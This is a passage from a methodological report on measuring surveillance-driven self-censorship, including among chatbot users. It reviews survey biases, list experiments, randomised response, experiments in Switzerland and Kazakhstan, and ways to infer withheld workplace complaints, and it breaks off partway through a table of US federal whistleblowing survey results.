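People remember what they did better than what they decided against. A question that someone almost typed last month left no reply or record to remind them of it, so surveys probably undercount such questions. If Penney is right that people conform without noticing, they cannot report doing so. One Pew respondent reported changing nothing, "at least consciously". PEN also asked its members about their friends and colleagues, but more than half of the answers on every action were "not sure" or "not applicable", and PEN left these results out of its findings.

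Memory errors can also inflate a count, because people often place an old event inside the period they are asked about. A shorter period reduces forgetting but can make this error a larger share of the count. Researchers limit the error by starting the period at a memorable event, or by interviewing people twice and leaving out of the second count anything they reported the first time. PEN's "past year or two" reaches back well before June 2013, so its figures would not measure the effect of the leaks even if everyone remembered perfectly.

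Hypothetical questions don't rely on memory, but people are poor at predicting their own behaviour and tend to choose the answer that sounds better. Most people like to think that they would speak up, so Pew's 86 percent is probably too high, and an estimate of silence based on it would be too low. When caution sounds sensible, people overstate how cautious they would be. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 British chatbot users, and 66 percent said they were "not at all" willing to give a chatbot identifying contact details, even if the task required it. Yet most chatbots require an email address to open an account, and few participants had signed up with an anonymous one.

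Leading wording usually makes the estimate too high. PEN's question gave surveillance as the reason for the action, so a writer who used Twitter less because they had tired of it could still attribute the change to surveillance. In the published questionnaire, the question follows about 30 others on surveillance and privacy, including one about "the government's secret program". PEN's researchers randomised the questions, but any order would have kept surveillance in respondents' minds.

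Respondents may not pay much attention to the reason given in a question. In Pew's survey, 17 percent said they had changed their social media privacy settings "in an effort to hide or shield" information from the government. A later question mentioned only privacy in general, and 19 percent said they had changed their settings since learning of the surveillance. If people had read both questions carefully, the first figure should have been much lower, because hiding posts from strangers does little to stop the NSA. One respondent who had adopted stronger passwords volunteered that it was because of recent data thefts from shops. An evaluator can check for careless agreement by asking some respondents about a surveillance programme that doesn't exist. If 6 percent say it made them more careful online, a similar share of the answers about the real programme may be worthless.

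#### Concern and conduct

Many people say they care about privacy and then give their data away, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. In PEN's survey, 85 percent were worried about government surveillance, but only 16 percent had avoided a topic in their writing or speaking. An evaluator who measured chilling by asking about worry would therefore overestimate it several times over.

People can also overreport what they do. In the British survey, 24 percent said they had read their chatbot's privacy policy, while an earlier British study found that fewer than 1 percent of users clicked on such policies. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the chatbot users may have counted reading a short summary or a list of frequently asked questions. But people probably exaggerate how careful they are. Penney's article quotes Solove on the same problem in court, where anyone could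 establish a chilling effect merely by claiming one.

The concern can be real despite the paradox. Malki and colleagues describe people who had decided that caution was pointless, including one who wrote that "not using the app doesn't even protect you". Such a person may be afraid and still ask everything she wants to, in which case she has lost privacy but hasn't been chilled.

#### Who answers

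Only 8 percent of the members PEN contacted completed its survey. People who care about surveillance were probably more likely to open an email about it, which would make the estimate too high. But the most frightened people may not have responded, which would make it too low. One writer commented that "even taking this survey makes me feel somewhat nervous". PEN acknowledged both problems.

Suppose that 10 percent of a population avoids a topic out of fear. A survey will show 25 percent if those people are three times as likely to answer as everyone else, and 3 percent if they are a quarter as likely. PEN's 4-point margin of error does not account for such differences, because it assumes that the people who answered are a random sample of the members. The 28 percent who said they had cut back on social media were about 148 people. The true share was about 2 percent if nobody else on the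 mailing list had cut back, and 94 percent if everyone else had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range much.

Selection can also distort comparisons between countries. PEN (2015) concluded from a later survey that writers in liberal democracies were censoring themselves at levels approaching those in non-democratic countries. The Intercept (2015) reported that the survey had 772 self-selected respondents in 50 countries, or about 15 per country. A frightened writer has far more reason to ignore such a survey in a dictatorship than in Canada. If the most frightened writers in dictatorships did ignore it, the two groups would look more alike than they are.

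Pew avoided self-selection at the first step by drawing its sample from a panel that a polling firm had recruited at random, but only 475 of the 1,537 panel members invited to join the study completed this survey. Weighting the answers by traits such as age and education corrects for who is missing only if frightened people are as likely to answer as others with the same traits. The British researchers did not mention privacy when recruiting, so people could not volunteer or refuse because of it.

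Comparisons within a survey can be more reliable than its totals. In PEN's survey, 34 percent of writers who communicated with people abroad at least weekly had avoided a topic or seriously considered doing so, compared with 22 percent of the rest. If both groups exaggerated by the same number of points, the 12-point gap would still be right. In interviews before the survey, PEN members said they thought the government was especially likely to monitor their exchanges with people abroad, so fear of monitoring could explain the gap. But writers with many contacts abroad may also work on more sensitive subjects, which could explain it too.

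### Hiding the individual answer

Some people will not admit that they avoided asking a question, because admitting it reveals what the question was about. A woman who says she was afraid to ask a chatbot about abortion has told the interviewer that she may have wanted one. Indirect methods let researchers estimate how common such behaviour is without learning who did it.

#### List experiments

In a list experiment, each respondent says how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. The researcher randomly gives half the sample a list of ordinary statements and the other half the same list with the sensitive statement added. For chatbot users, the lists might be:

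| Control list | Treatment list |
|---|---|
| I asked a chatbot for a recipe | I asked a chatbot for a recipe |
| I used a chatbot for work or study | I used a chatbot for work or study |
| I asked a chatbot to translate something | I asked a chatbot to translate something |
| I used a chatbot on my phone | I used a chatbot on my phone |
| | I decided not to ask a chatbot something because of who might find out |

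Everyone answers the same question: "How many of these things did you do in the past 30 days?" The estimated share of people who held back is the difference between the average answers:

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{Y}_T - \bar{Y}_C$$

If the treatment group averages 2.3 and the control group 2.0, then 30 percent held back.

This works only if the groups are alike apart from the list, which random assignment ensures on average. The extra statement must not change how people count the other four, for instance by making them suspicious of the whole list. People must also count the sensitive statement honestly. Someone for whom all five are true would reveal the sensitive one by answering "five", so she may say "four" and make the estimate too low. Researchers therefore include at least one statement that is true of few people. They can also include two that are rarely true of the same person, which makes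 the totals vary less.

The privacy is expensive because the answers to the four ordinary statements add noise. If the item counts have a variance of 1 and each group has 1,000 people, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}} \approx 0.045$$

and the 95 percent confidence interval is about ±9 percentage points. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have an interval of about ±2 points if 30 percent said yes:

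$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{2000}} \approx 0.02$$

A list experiment would need about 38,000 people to match that precision. For a subgroup of 200, such as users in states that ban abortion, the interval widens to ±28 points, which is almost useless.

A list experiment is less precise than a direct question, but it can still be better if direct answers are badly biased. With 2,000 people, its typical error is smaller only if concealment lowers the direct estimate by more than about 4 points. Blair, Coppock and Moor's *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that such biases were typically below 10 points and in some fields close to zero. A list experiment therefore makes sense when the sample is large and the subject is dangerous, but a direct question is usually better for a small survey about everyday caution.

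#### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. In a common later version, each respondent rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. She must say "yes" if she rolls a 1 and "no" if she rolls a 6, and she tells the truth on any other roll. Nobody else sees the die, so a "yes" may mean only that she rolled a 1.

If π is the share of people who held back and λ is the share who say "yes", then

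$$\lambda = \frac{1}{6} + \frac{2}{3}\pi \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{\pi} = \frac{\hat{\lambda} - 1/6}{2/3}$$

Suppose 36.7 percent say "yes". Subtracting the 16.7 percent who had to say it because of their die roll leaves 20 percent, and dividing that by two-thirds gives an estimate of 30 percent. With 2,000 respondents, the interval is about ±3 points, much narrower than a list experiment's.

The die protects respondents only partly. If 30 percent of people held back, someone who says "yes" has a 68 percent chance of being one of them. Some respondents also refuse to say "yes" when the roll requires it. If a tenth of all respondents say "no" whatever they roll, the estimate drops from 30 percent to about 24 percent. An online die is especially unsuitable for a survey about surveillance, because nervous respondents have good reason to think the website records the roll. Respondents should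 use a real die or coin instead.

#### Checks against known answers

Researchers can test these methods when they know the truth from another source. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) did this in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, using a 2011 referendum in which Mississippi voters rejected an anti-abortion amendment. When asked directly, too few people admitted to voting against it. Indirect methods came much closer to the official count, and randomised response was among the most accurate.

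Other tests are less encouraging. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, 2005) reviewed studies that checked individual answers against records. Randomised response still missed more than a third of the people known to have done the sensitive thing, only slightly better than face-to-face interviews. Höglinger and Jann (*More Is Not Always Better*, 2018) had online workers play dice games in which they could cheat for money, then asked whether they had cheated. No variant of randomised response they tried did better overall than a direct question, and one wrongly identified a substantial number of honest players as cheats.

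The online result is the most relevant to chatbot users, who will usually answer on a screen with nobody to explain the procedure. Indirect methods also can't correct for people who have forgotten the questions they didn't ask, or who exaggerate their caution. The writers PEN surveyed were probably not ashamed of censoring themselves, and some may have been glad to report it in protest, so a list experiment would have made their answers less precise without making them more honest.

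### What chatbot users withhold and disclose

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. About 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their own would stay private. Even so, 47 percent discussed health with ChatGPT, 35 percent personal finances, 27 percent mental health and 13 percent legal matters.

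People may call their chats sensitive because they have typed sensitive things into them, so these results may not show a privacy paradox, though they look like one. The questionnaire also covered only the topics people discussed, not the ones they avoided, so the 47 percent could be everyone who wanted health advice or only half of them. Item non-response can't reveal avoidance either, because participants had to answer every question, and anyone nervous about one could only answer falsely or quit the survey.

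Another part of the survey gives reason for caution about hypothetical questions. Participants judged 30 invented cases in which someone shared their conversations. Their concern did not differ detectably when the recipient was a hospital rather than a government agency. It seems likelier that participants stopped noticing the details after a dozen near-identical paragraphs than that Americans do not mind which of the two reads their chats.

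The British survey came closer to measuring what people hold back. Twenty-seven percent of respondents said they had removed sensitive information from their prompts, and 31 percent said they had deleted their chat history. Only 7 percent had opted out of having their conversations used to train models. About 21 percent were not at all willing to share their medical history even when it was relevant, compared with 93 percent for banking details. Many of these refusals, especially over banking details, are ordinary caution rather than a chilling effect.

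Usage logs can easily miss the partial loss when users leave out details, because they still ask a question. One participant worked hard to share nothing personal but found that "the responses I get back are too generic". Being able to delete a chat afterwards may instead make people willing to ask. Their confidence may be misplaced, though, because about three-quarters expected deletion to erase their chat history permanently and at once, while OpenAI's standard practice was to keep deleted chats for 30 days. Telling users about this delay could therefore make some of them hold back.

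Interviews give the clearest example of a question someone chose not to ask. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Fifteen had deliberately withheld information such as their names or health details. One participant, from Tennessee, had wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage, but said, "I didn't because I didn't want to share that". She had rated her privacy concern at 2 out of 10 when she signed up for the study, so a survey that used concern to measure avoidance would have missed her.

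Eleven of the same people had given chatbots personal information, including their period dates and hormone test results. One woman in Ohio, where abortion is legal, had described her symptoms during an abortion at home and asked when to worry about the bleeding.

In states that ban abortion, six participants said they would avoid asking a chatbot about it, and two said they had asked or would. In states where it is legal, four would avoid it and five had asked or would. Fear of prosecution could explain this difference, and several participants gave it as their reason. But a gap this small among so few people could easily be chance, and some of the answers are hypothetical. Kaleva and colleagues also chose participants to cover a range of states and levels of concern, so the figure of 15 out of 18 can't be used to estimate how common withholding is among American women. The study also probably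 missed people who were really afraid of leaving a record, because taking part meant joining a recorded video call about abortion.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* covered 1,944 American adults in June 2026. Among those who used AI, 32 percent had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as a close friend, parent or doctor. Only 25 percent of all respondents knew that courts or police can subpoena chats. If awareness is that low, much of the potential chilling effect has not happened yet. But DuckDuckGo promotes its own private chatbot alongside the results and benefits when people worry about other chatbots. It also ran the survey itself, using an online panel, and did not weight the results. The figures are a reason to repeat the questions in an independent survey.

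None of these studies uses a survey's main advantage over usage logs, which is that it can ask people why they don't use chatbots. The three academic studies recruited only people who had used chatbots, and two of them required use at least once a month. DuckDuckGo included non-users but published nothing about whether fear had kept them away. Somebody who closed her account after reading about a subpoena would not have qualified for the two surveys that required monthly use, and nothing in DuckDuckGo's published results would identify her.

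### Asking about one recent occasion

A better questionnaire would include former users and people who have never used a chatbot. It would begin with the unasked question and leave privacy until later, so that respondents supply the reason themselves. Surveys of employees do something similar when they establish whether someone saw wrongdoing before asking whether they reported it. An evaluator could use questions like these:

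1. When did you last use an AI chatbot, if ever?
2. In the past 30 days, did you think of asking a chatbot something and then decide not to?
3. Think of the most recent time. Roughly when was it, and what was happening?
4. What was the general subject? You can choose "I'd rather not say".
5. Why did you decide not to ask? Please answer in your own words.
6. Which of these was the main reason: you expected a poor answer, you expected a refusal, you found a better source, you no longer needed to know, you worried about who might see it, or something else?
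7. If you worried about who might see it, whom did you have in mind?
8. What did you do instead: ask the chatbot in vaguer terms, use another chatbot or a search engine, ask a person, or nothing?
9. Did you find out what you wanted to know?
10. How many other times in the past 30 days did you decide not to ask for the same reason?
11. Before today, had you heard that courts or police can sometimes obtain people's conversations with chatbots?

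In questions 2 and 10, an evaluator could replace "the past 30 days" with the time since a memorable date about a month ago, so that people are less likely to include older occasions. The reasons in question 6 should appear in random order, because people favour the first acceptable option. Question 11 comes last because it could cause the fear that the earlier questions are meant to measure. People who have given up chatbots may have no unasked question from the past 30 days, so the survey should also ask former users why they stopped and people who have never used one why they never started.

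Suppose 2,000 people answer and 300 remember a recent question they didn't ask the chatbot. Of these, 90 say the main reason was worry about who might see it. Among the 90, 35 went to another service or a person instead, 15 asked the chatbot something vaguer, and 40 did nothing. The 35 count as displacement, and the 15 as a partial loss that would look like ordinary use in the logs. The 40 count as suppressed questions. They make up 2 percent of respondents, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. A list experiment with the same 2,000 people could not distinguish 2 percent from zero.

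## Randomised experiments on self-censorship

Surveys rely on people's own accounts of why they kept quiet, but randomised experiments don't. Researchers remind a randomly chosen group of participants that somebody may be watching, and give the rest a similar text without the reminder. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, nervousness and everything else. If the reminded group then says less, the reminder is the likely cause, because school holidays, news stories and changes in record-keeping affect both groups equally.

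### What a reminder measures

The comparison group still lives with surveillance. Its members own phones, read about data leaks and may have stopped searching for certain things years ago. An experiment that reminds the other group of surveillance therefore measures the effect of having it more on their minds (its salience), not the effect of surveillance itself.

Let Y(s, r) be the number of lawful actions a person takes, where s is 1 if the surveillance exists and r is 1 if she has just had a reminder of it. Then

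$$\text{Effect of the reminder} = E[Y(1,0)] - E[Y(1,1)]$$

$$\text{Everyday loss from surveillance} = E[Y(0,0)] - E[Y(1,0)]$$

The measured effect of reminding people about surveillance is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the harm of surveillance. Suppose people would make 100 searches in a world without surveillance, make 90 in ordinary life, and make 87 just after a reminder. An experiment that compares the last two finds a loss of 3, although the everyday loss is 10. If they instead make 99 in ordinary life and 90 after a reminder, the experiment finds a loss of 9, although the everyday loss is 1.

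Evaluators sometimes want to measure the effect of salience itself, for instance to predict how people will respond to a newspaper story. A company with a new AI system can go further and randomise the system itself, by switching it on in some offices and telling the staff there. The comparison offices are then free of that system, though they may still have others.

### Nineteen prompts in Switzerland

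Festic and colleagues ran their experiment in September and October 2023. The polling company YouGov recruited 1,026 internet users who matched the German-speaking Swiss online population in age, gender and education. Over six weeks, participants received 19 prompts on their phones or computers. Each prompt included a notification, a short news article on a sensitive subject and some questions.

For each person and each prompt, a random draw gave a 70 percent chance that the notification and the article would both mention data collection. One control article covered new abortion bans in US states. The matching treatment article was about women deleting their period-tracking apps for fear that the data could be used in connection with the bans.

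Participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the subject online. They said whether they felt comfortable searching for information about it and, if so, pasted in a link they had found. On some subjects they also got a personal question, such as whether they had had a COVID vaccine, and could reply that they didn't feel comfortable answering online.

| Outcome | Same person, with and without a reminder | Different people, all reminders compared with none |
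|---|---|---|
| Comfort sharing an opinion (1 to 5) | −0.17 (−0.21 to −0.13) | −0.42 (−0.93 to +0.09) |
| Searching for information | odds × 0.87 (0.79 to 0.95) | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) |
| Disclosing personal information | odds × 0.77 (0.64 to 0.93) | −0.03 (−0.09 to +0.03) |

Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals. In the last column, the search and disclosure figures are changes in the share of prompts a person was comfortable with, so −0.19 means a drop of 19 percentage points.

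The effects in the middle column are small. Based on the variances in the paper, 0.17 points is about an eighth of a standard deviation. A reminder would lower a 50 percent chance of searching to 46.5 percent. A 95 percent chance of answering the personal question would fall to about 93.6 percent.

It is less clear that a feeling of being watched caused these effects. Participants also rated statements such as "My every move is watched online", and the treatment articles raised their agreement by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by four times as much. Perhaps the scale measures a general belief that barely changes from week to week, while the articles made people nervous about one subject. Or the articles may have made the subjects themselves seem more dangerous. For example, an article about women deleting their apps reminds readers about data collection,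 but it also describes people who are frightened.

#### Occasions and people

The middle column shows within-person effects, which compare each participant's behaviour with and without a reminder, so her usual level of caution does not affect the result. The last column shows between-person effects, which compare people who happened to get many reminders with people who got few. Only the result for searching is statistically significant in that column, and a p-value of 0.031 is not strong evidence when there are three tests.

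Festic and colleagues suggest that chilling effects are mainly momentary reactions and do not necessarily turn into stable differences between people. That may be right, but the between-person results provide little evidence either way. Participants had a 70 percent chance of a reminder at each of 19 prompts, so nearly four in five would get between 11 and 15 reminders, and even the most and least exposed had fairly similar experiences. If the effect of each reminder wore off at once, someone who got all 19 would still average 0.17 points less comfort than someone who got none. If the fear built up, the gap would be larger. The estimate of −0.42 is compatible with both possibilities and with no effect.

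The within-person effects don't answer the question either. Any fear left over from last week's article lowers comfort equally at this week's treatment and control prompts, so it cancels out of the comparison. An analyst could look for lasting change more directly in the same data by checking whether a reminder at one prompt lowers comfort at the next.

An early report on the experiment, *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance*, links the participants' growing sense of being watched to the idea that chilling effects accumulate. But participants also answered the same questions about being watched up to 19 times, which alone could have made them more suspicious. Their comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, more than a single reminder lowered it. Everyone got reminders, so there is no comparison group to show how much of either trend the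 reminders caused.

#### Comfort, conduct and missing people

The clearest result, for opinions, is about how comfortable people said they would feel. Nobody had to post anything, and people who feel uneasy may still post. The other two outcomes are closer to actual behaviour, because participants had to paste a real link or decline a real question. But declining to tell a university whether you are vaccinated still differs from declining to tell your followers.

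The analysis also leaves out the 199 people who completed fewer than 12 prompts. If the articles frightened some of them into quitting, the most affected people are missing, even though the remaining 827 matched the population by age, gender and education. The possible error is limited, because the average effect on opinions would be −0.14 instead of −0.17 if the reminders did nothing to the missing people, and −0.20 if the reminders affected them twice as much as the others. The statistical model can handle people with few answers, so including them would have been a simple check.

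Festic and colleagues also dropped two subjects, cyber grooming and household electricity use, because the treatment articles on them had not raised participants' sense of being watched. They made this choice after seeing the data, but they based it on the sense of being watched and not on comfort, so it is less likely to have biased the results.

The following spring, 33 participants joined two-hour focus groups. Most recognised themselves in their results, and several thought they held back less in the experiment than in everyday life because they trusted the university. The researchers take this as a sign that the experiment underestimates chilling effects. This is weak evidence, because the moderators had first shown participants their own results, which invites agreement.

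The researchers had planned to hold separate groups for people who had shown a chilling effect and people who had not, but they concluded that nobody belonged in the second. This is hard to reconcile with their own model, in which the effect on opinions varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of −0.17. That implies that about one person in six became more comfortable after a reminder. Elsewhere they report rare cases of such a "warming effect" and suggest reactance as the reason.

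### Declining to answer in Kazakhstan

Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested the effect of reminding people about government surveillance in Kazakhstan, where speaking up can be dangerous. In January 2022, the government put down mass protests, with thousands of arrests and hundreds of deaths. In November 2023, 5,025 people in the country completed an online survey that showed each of them one of three texts at random. One said the government might be able to access information about online activity, another said encryption kept their answers confidential, and the third gave ordinary instructions with neither message.

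They then said whether four things were generally justified, and could choose "prefer not to answer". Three of the questions were politically sensitive. The fourth, about working more than 50 hours a week, was a placebo that should not worry anyone. These are the shares who declined each sensitive question:

| Question | Ordinary instructions | Surveillance reminder | Privacy assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
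| Joining protests for political change | 28.6% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Helping Russia avoid Western sanctions | 31.7% | 34.2% | 31.1% |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 31.6% | 34.8% | 32.3% |

Across the three questions, the reminder raised refusals by 3.3 percentage points. This appears in the main results table as 0.003, evidently a misprint for 0.033. About 69 percent of people given the ordinary instructions answered, so the reminder reduced the number of answers by nearly 5 percent. Refusals of the placebo question did not change.

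Item non-response of this kind is a suppressed action that the researcher observes directly. The respondent reaches a question she could answer with one tap, but declines. She doesn't have to remember an occasion or explain her motive, and the researcher doesn't need a list experiment to hide her answer. Many people decline because they have no opinion or dislike surveys, but random assignment puts equal shares of them in each group on average. Subtracting the control group's non-response rate from that of the group shown the reminder therefore gives the non-response that the reminder caused.

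A count of refusals can still miss some self-censorship, because a frightened person may give the safe answer instead of none. Refusals can also distort the results among people who do answer. After the reminder, the share calling the invasion unjustified fell by 4.2 points, while the share calling it justified rose by 0.9. Among people who gave an opinion, measured support for the invasion therefore rose from about 37 to 40 percent. Some of this rise could be chance, but a pollster who dropped the refusals would have reported more support for the war.

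The average effect is probably real, though less certain than it looks. The reported standard error of 0.9 points is about what you'd get if all 15,075 answers were independent, but each person gave three. If everyone had answered either all three questions or none, the correct standard error would be about 1.6 points, and the 3.3-point effect would only just be significant. The protest question doesn't have this problem, because each person answered it once, and its rise is significant by itself. The rise for the invasion question is borderline, and the rise for the sanctions question is not significant.

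Karpa also found that the reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media but only 0.9 points among people who did not. He suggests that well-informed citizens know better which subjects are dangerous. But people who did not follow foreign media were already refusing much more often, so they had fewer answers left to withhold. The difference between the groups is also less certain than the average effect, since correlated answers would widen its margin of error too. Higher education, another sign of being well informed, made no significant difference.

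#### The assurance that did nothing

Refusals were 0.3 points higher with the privacy assurance than without it, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Karpa suggests this is due to loss aversion, with people reacting more to losing privacy than to gaining it. He also says that privacy technology is no solution for improving political debate. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one paragraph of survey instructions, and he concedes that the assurance may have been less striking than the reminder.

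Respondents may also not have believed the assurance of privacy. Kazakhstan requires people to register SIM cards with an identity document, and the survey paid each respondent through a phone number, so anyone who had thought about this would have had good reason to be careful. A better test would change how private the survey actually is as well as the wording, for instance by letting some people take part without giving a phone number.

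### Why some experiments find nothing

Other experiments have used smaller samples and milder reminders. Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 article, *Under Surveillance*, examines how government surveillance affects the spiral of silence, a theory that people hide views they believe to be unpopular. Perceived surveillance was associated with less willingness to speak, mainly among people who thought most others disagreed with them. The study measured what participants intended to do. Wayne State University introduces the article in *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*.

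In *Cookies and Content Moderation* (2023), a later experiment with 540 Americans, Stoycheff varied a website's privacy policy. Some versions mentioned cookies, the small files that let sites track visitors, and others mentioned content moderation. Both provoked negative feelings, but only the mention of cookies chilled political expression. Adding a national security justification reduced some of the fear but not the chill. If fear alone caused the chill, reducing it should have made people more willing to speak. The drop in fear may have been too small to matter, or people may have held back for another reason, such as the conformity Penney describes.

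In their survey article *Chilling Effects as a Result of Corporate Surveillance* (2024), Strycharz and Segijn give the example of companies that monitor people's television viewing to personalise what they see elsewhere. In a separate advertising experiment published the same year, they varied the method of data collection among 536 participants in the United States and the Netherlands. According to Festic and colleagues, the chilling effect depended on the method and was more common among Americans.

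In *Is knowledge power?*, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) gave 500 Austrian students, mostly women, facts about data collection or instruction in protecting their privacy. The study used the students' browser histories. Neither the facts nor the instruction significantly changed behaviour. Students who had learned the facts reported less chilling over time.

One explanation is that factual information does not act as a threat. In terms of the earlier inequality, a person who imagines that the police read everything may lower p when she learns how data collection works. News of women deleting their apps raises both p and H, because it describes a bad outcome and suggests that other people expect it. Evaluators should therefore not assume that a plain explanation of a system will frighten people as much as a news story about it.

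The studies also measure different outcomes. Most of the positive results come from measures of comfort, intentions or answers given minutes after the reminder, while browser histories record what people do once they have returned to their usual activities. A passing worry could easily change a rating without affecting a week of browsing.

Sample size may matter just as much. If Stubenvoll and Binder divided their 500 students evenly into three groups, they had about a one in five chance of detecting an effect as small as the Swiss one on opinions, so their result doesn't rule out a small effect, though it is evidence against a large one. Small samples also inflate positive findings. With 540 people in two equal groups, a difference must be at least about 0.17 standard deviations to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.13, every significant estimate will be too high.

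### An AI reader, a human reader or none

An obvious way to test whether AI systems cause self-censorship is to tell people that either a human, an AI program or nobody will read their words, and then record what they write. Several recent experiments have used parts of this design.

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found in five experiments on tracking at work that people accepted tracking by technology alone more readily than tracking by humans, because they worried less about negative judgement. This supports the doubt about whether machine scrutiny will frighten people as much as human scrutiny did. But acceptance is an attitude, and it doesn't show how people behave when they are tracked. An employee may prefer the algorithm and still avoid voicing complaints where it could record them, particularly if a manager reads its output.

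*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) measures actual speech, drawing on three laboratory experiments with 114 participants in total. Participants answered personal questions from a human, a humanoid robot and a Google smart speaker, producing 606 recorded disclosures. The laboratory recorded every conversation, so the comparison varies who asks but not who keeps a record. A participant might tell the speaker more because it cannot show disapproval, which would not indicate whether she fears having her data stored.

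In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers learn that an AI detector will check their text. The outcome is again what people write, and the warning is added to the ordinary experience of being in a study. But the warning is about using AI to write the text, so a writer who changes her style may be trying to avoid sounding like AI, without holding back anything she wanted to say.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) has a design worth borrowing. Its 220 American participants did 50 rounds of a task with advice from an AI program. All of them expected a short video call with a researcher afterwards, but only the treatment group expected the researcher to review how often they had followed the advice. Nervousness about talking to a stranger therefore could not explain a difference between the groups. The experiment also measured choices with real stakes, because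 right answers could earn a $5 bonus.

An evaluator could adapt this to self-censorship by asking people to write a few sentences about a problem at work or a political opinion. Everyone would get the same request, but the instructions would vary in saying that a researcher, an AI program or nobody would read the text first. The evaluator would measure whether people write anything, how much they write, and how specific it is, as rated by people who do not know which instructions each participant saw. If 70 percent of people normally answer, detecting a fall to 67 percent with 80 percent power takes about 3,800 people in each group, so an experiment with 220 participants would almost certainly miss it.

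### Guessing the purpose

Participants who work out what a study is about may do what they think the researchers want. Someone who has just read a paragraph on government monitoring, for example, might decline to answer a question for that reason. Researchers call this a demand effect, and in the results it would look the same as chilling.

The risk that participants guess the hypothesis and act to confirm it may be smaller than it sounds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* cites Mummolo and Peterson (2019), who told some of their more than 12,000 participants the hypothesis and found that this did not change the treatment effects. Karpa's placebo question also helps, because people who declined to please him might have declined that one too. In the Swiss experiment, each participant saw both kinds of article and so had more chances to spot the difference. However, the researchers said the study was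 about online news, and focus group members had mostly noticed nothing.

### Small effects in short experiments

The experiments that found effects were also short. Karpa's respondents answered just after reading the reminder, so his results can't show whether it still affected them the next day. People do not normally get a warning about surveillance just before they give an opinion, so multiplying his three points by the adult population of Kazakhstan would not show how many people there censor themselves.

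*The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) describes the effects in this field as generally small. The experiments may even exaggerate how much people hold back from actions that matter. The benefit of answering, B, is close to zero for participants, so a slight worry is enough to stop them, whereas a patient with alarming symptoms has a strong reason to ask anyway. However, Daoust-Braun and colleagues surveyed 898 Swiss internet users and found no sign that a stronger need to communicate weakened the link between noticing data collection and holding back. Their survey is correlational, so an experiment that randomly varied what people gain by speaking could test this better.

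### Frightening people on purpose

An experiment on chilling effects works by making some people less willing to do something lawful. The Swiss participants together received more than 10,000 reminders and learned the study's real purpose only after the six weeks ended. An ethics board had approved this, and the articles were based on real news, so participants read little that they could not have found in a newspaper. Still, if Büchi and colleagues are right that each scare slightly lowers the general level of free communication, the experiment caused a little of the harm it was measuring.

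Researchers can limit that harm by using only true statements, explaining the study promptly and checking some weeks later that participants feel comfortable again. They should also keep reminders away from anyone who urgently needs help, because a person discouraged from asking about chest pain or suicide could die, a far greater risk than discouraging a survey answer.

Survey answers can endanger respondents where the government punishes dissent. Karpa had approval from a Kazakh university's ethics committee, but a file of opinions about protests would be useful to the police if they could link it to phone numbers. Researchers can reduce this risk by collecting payment details on a separate form, with nothing to connect them to the answers.

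## Withheld complaints and whistleblowing

Karpa could measure refusals in Kazakhstan because he knew how many people had seen each question. A company that suspects its staff are holding back complaints usually knows only how many complaints arrived. That number is a product:

$$R = O \times r$$

R is the number of reports, O is the number of people who observed wrongdoing, and r is the reporting rate, the share of those people who reported it.

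A drop in reports doesn't by itself show whether conduct improved or fewer witnesses spoke up. Suppose a company received 100 reports last year and 80 this year. If 200 people saw wrongdoing each year, the reporting rate fell from 50 to 40 percent and the company lost 20 warnings. If the rate stayed at 50 percent, the number of people who saw wrongdoing fell from 200 to 160, and conduct improved. Conduct could also have become much worse, because the company would still have received 80 reports if 400 people saw wrongdoing this year and only one in five reported it.

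A rise in reports is just as ambiguous. Suppose the company opens a protected channel, such as an anonymous hotline run by an outside law firm. Over the next year, the number of people who see wrongdoing falls from 200 to 160, but the share who report it rises from 50 to 75 percent. The number of reports rises from 100 to 120, even though fewer people saw wrongdoing. A board that used the count as a measure of misconduct would conclude that the hotline had failed, and a manager whose bonus depended on a low count would have a reason to discourage people from using the hotline.

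O also counts what people noticed rather than what happened, so training staff to recognise fraud will raise O even if the amount of fraud is steady. An easy channel also attracts minor complaints, such as those about the canteen, so the company should separately count the reports that an investigation confirmed.

### Asking what people saw

The obvious way to find O is to ask staff whether they saw wrongdoing, and then ask those who did whether they reported it. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears appeals from federal employees, did this in 1992 and again in 2010. More than 13,000 employees answered the first survey and about 42,000 answered the second. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares the results:

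| | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw illegal or wasteful activity in the past year | 17.7% | 11.1% |
| Of those, did not report it | 39.8% | 35.0% |
| Of those, told their immediate supervisor | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| Of those, told the agency's inspector general | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Of people who reported, became known as the source | 53.1% | 42.5% |
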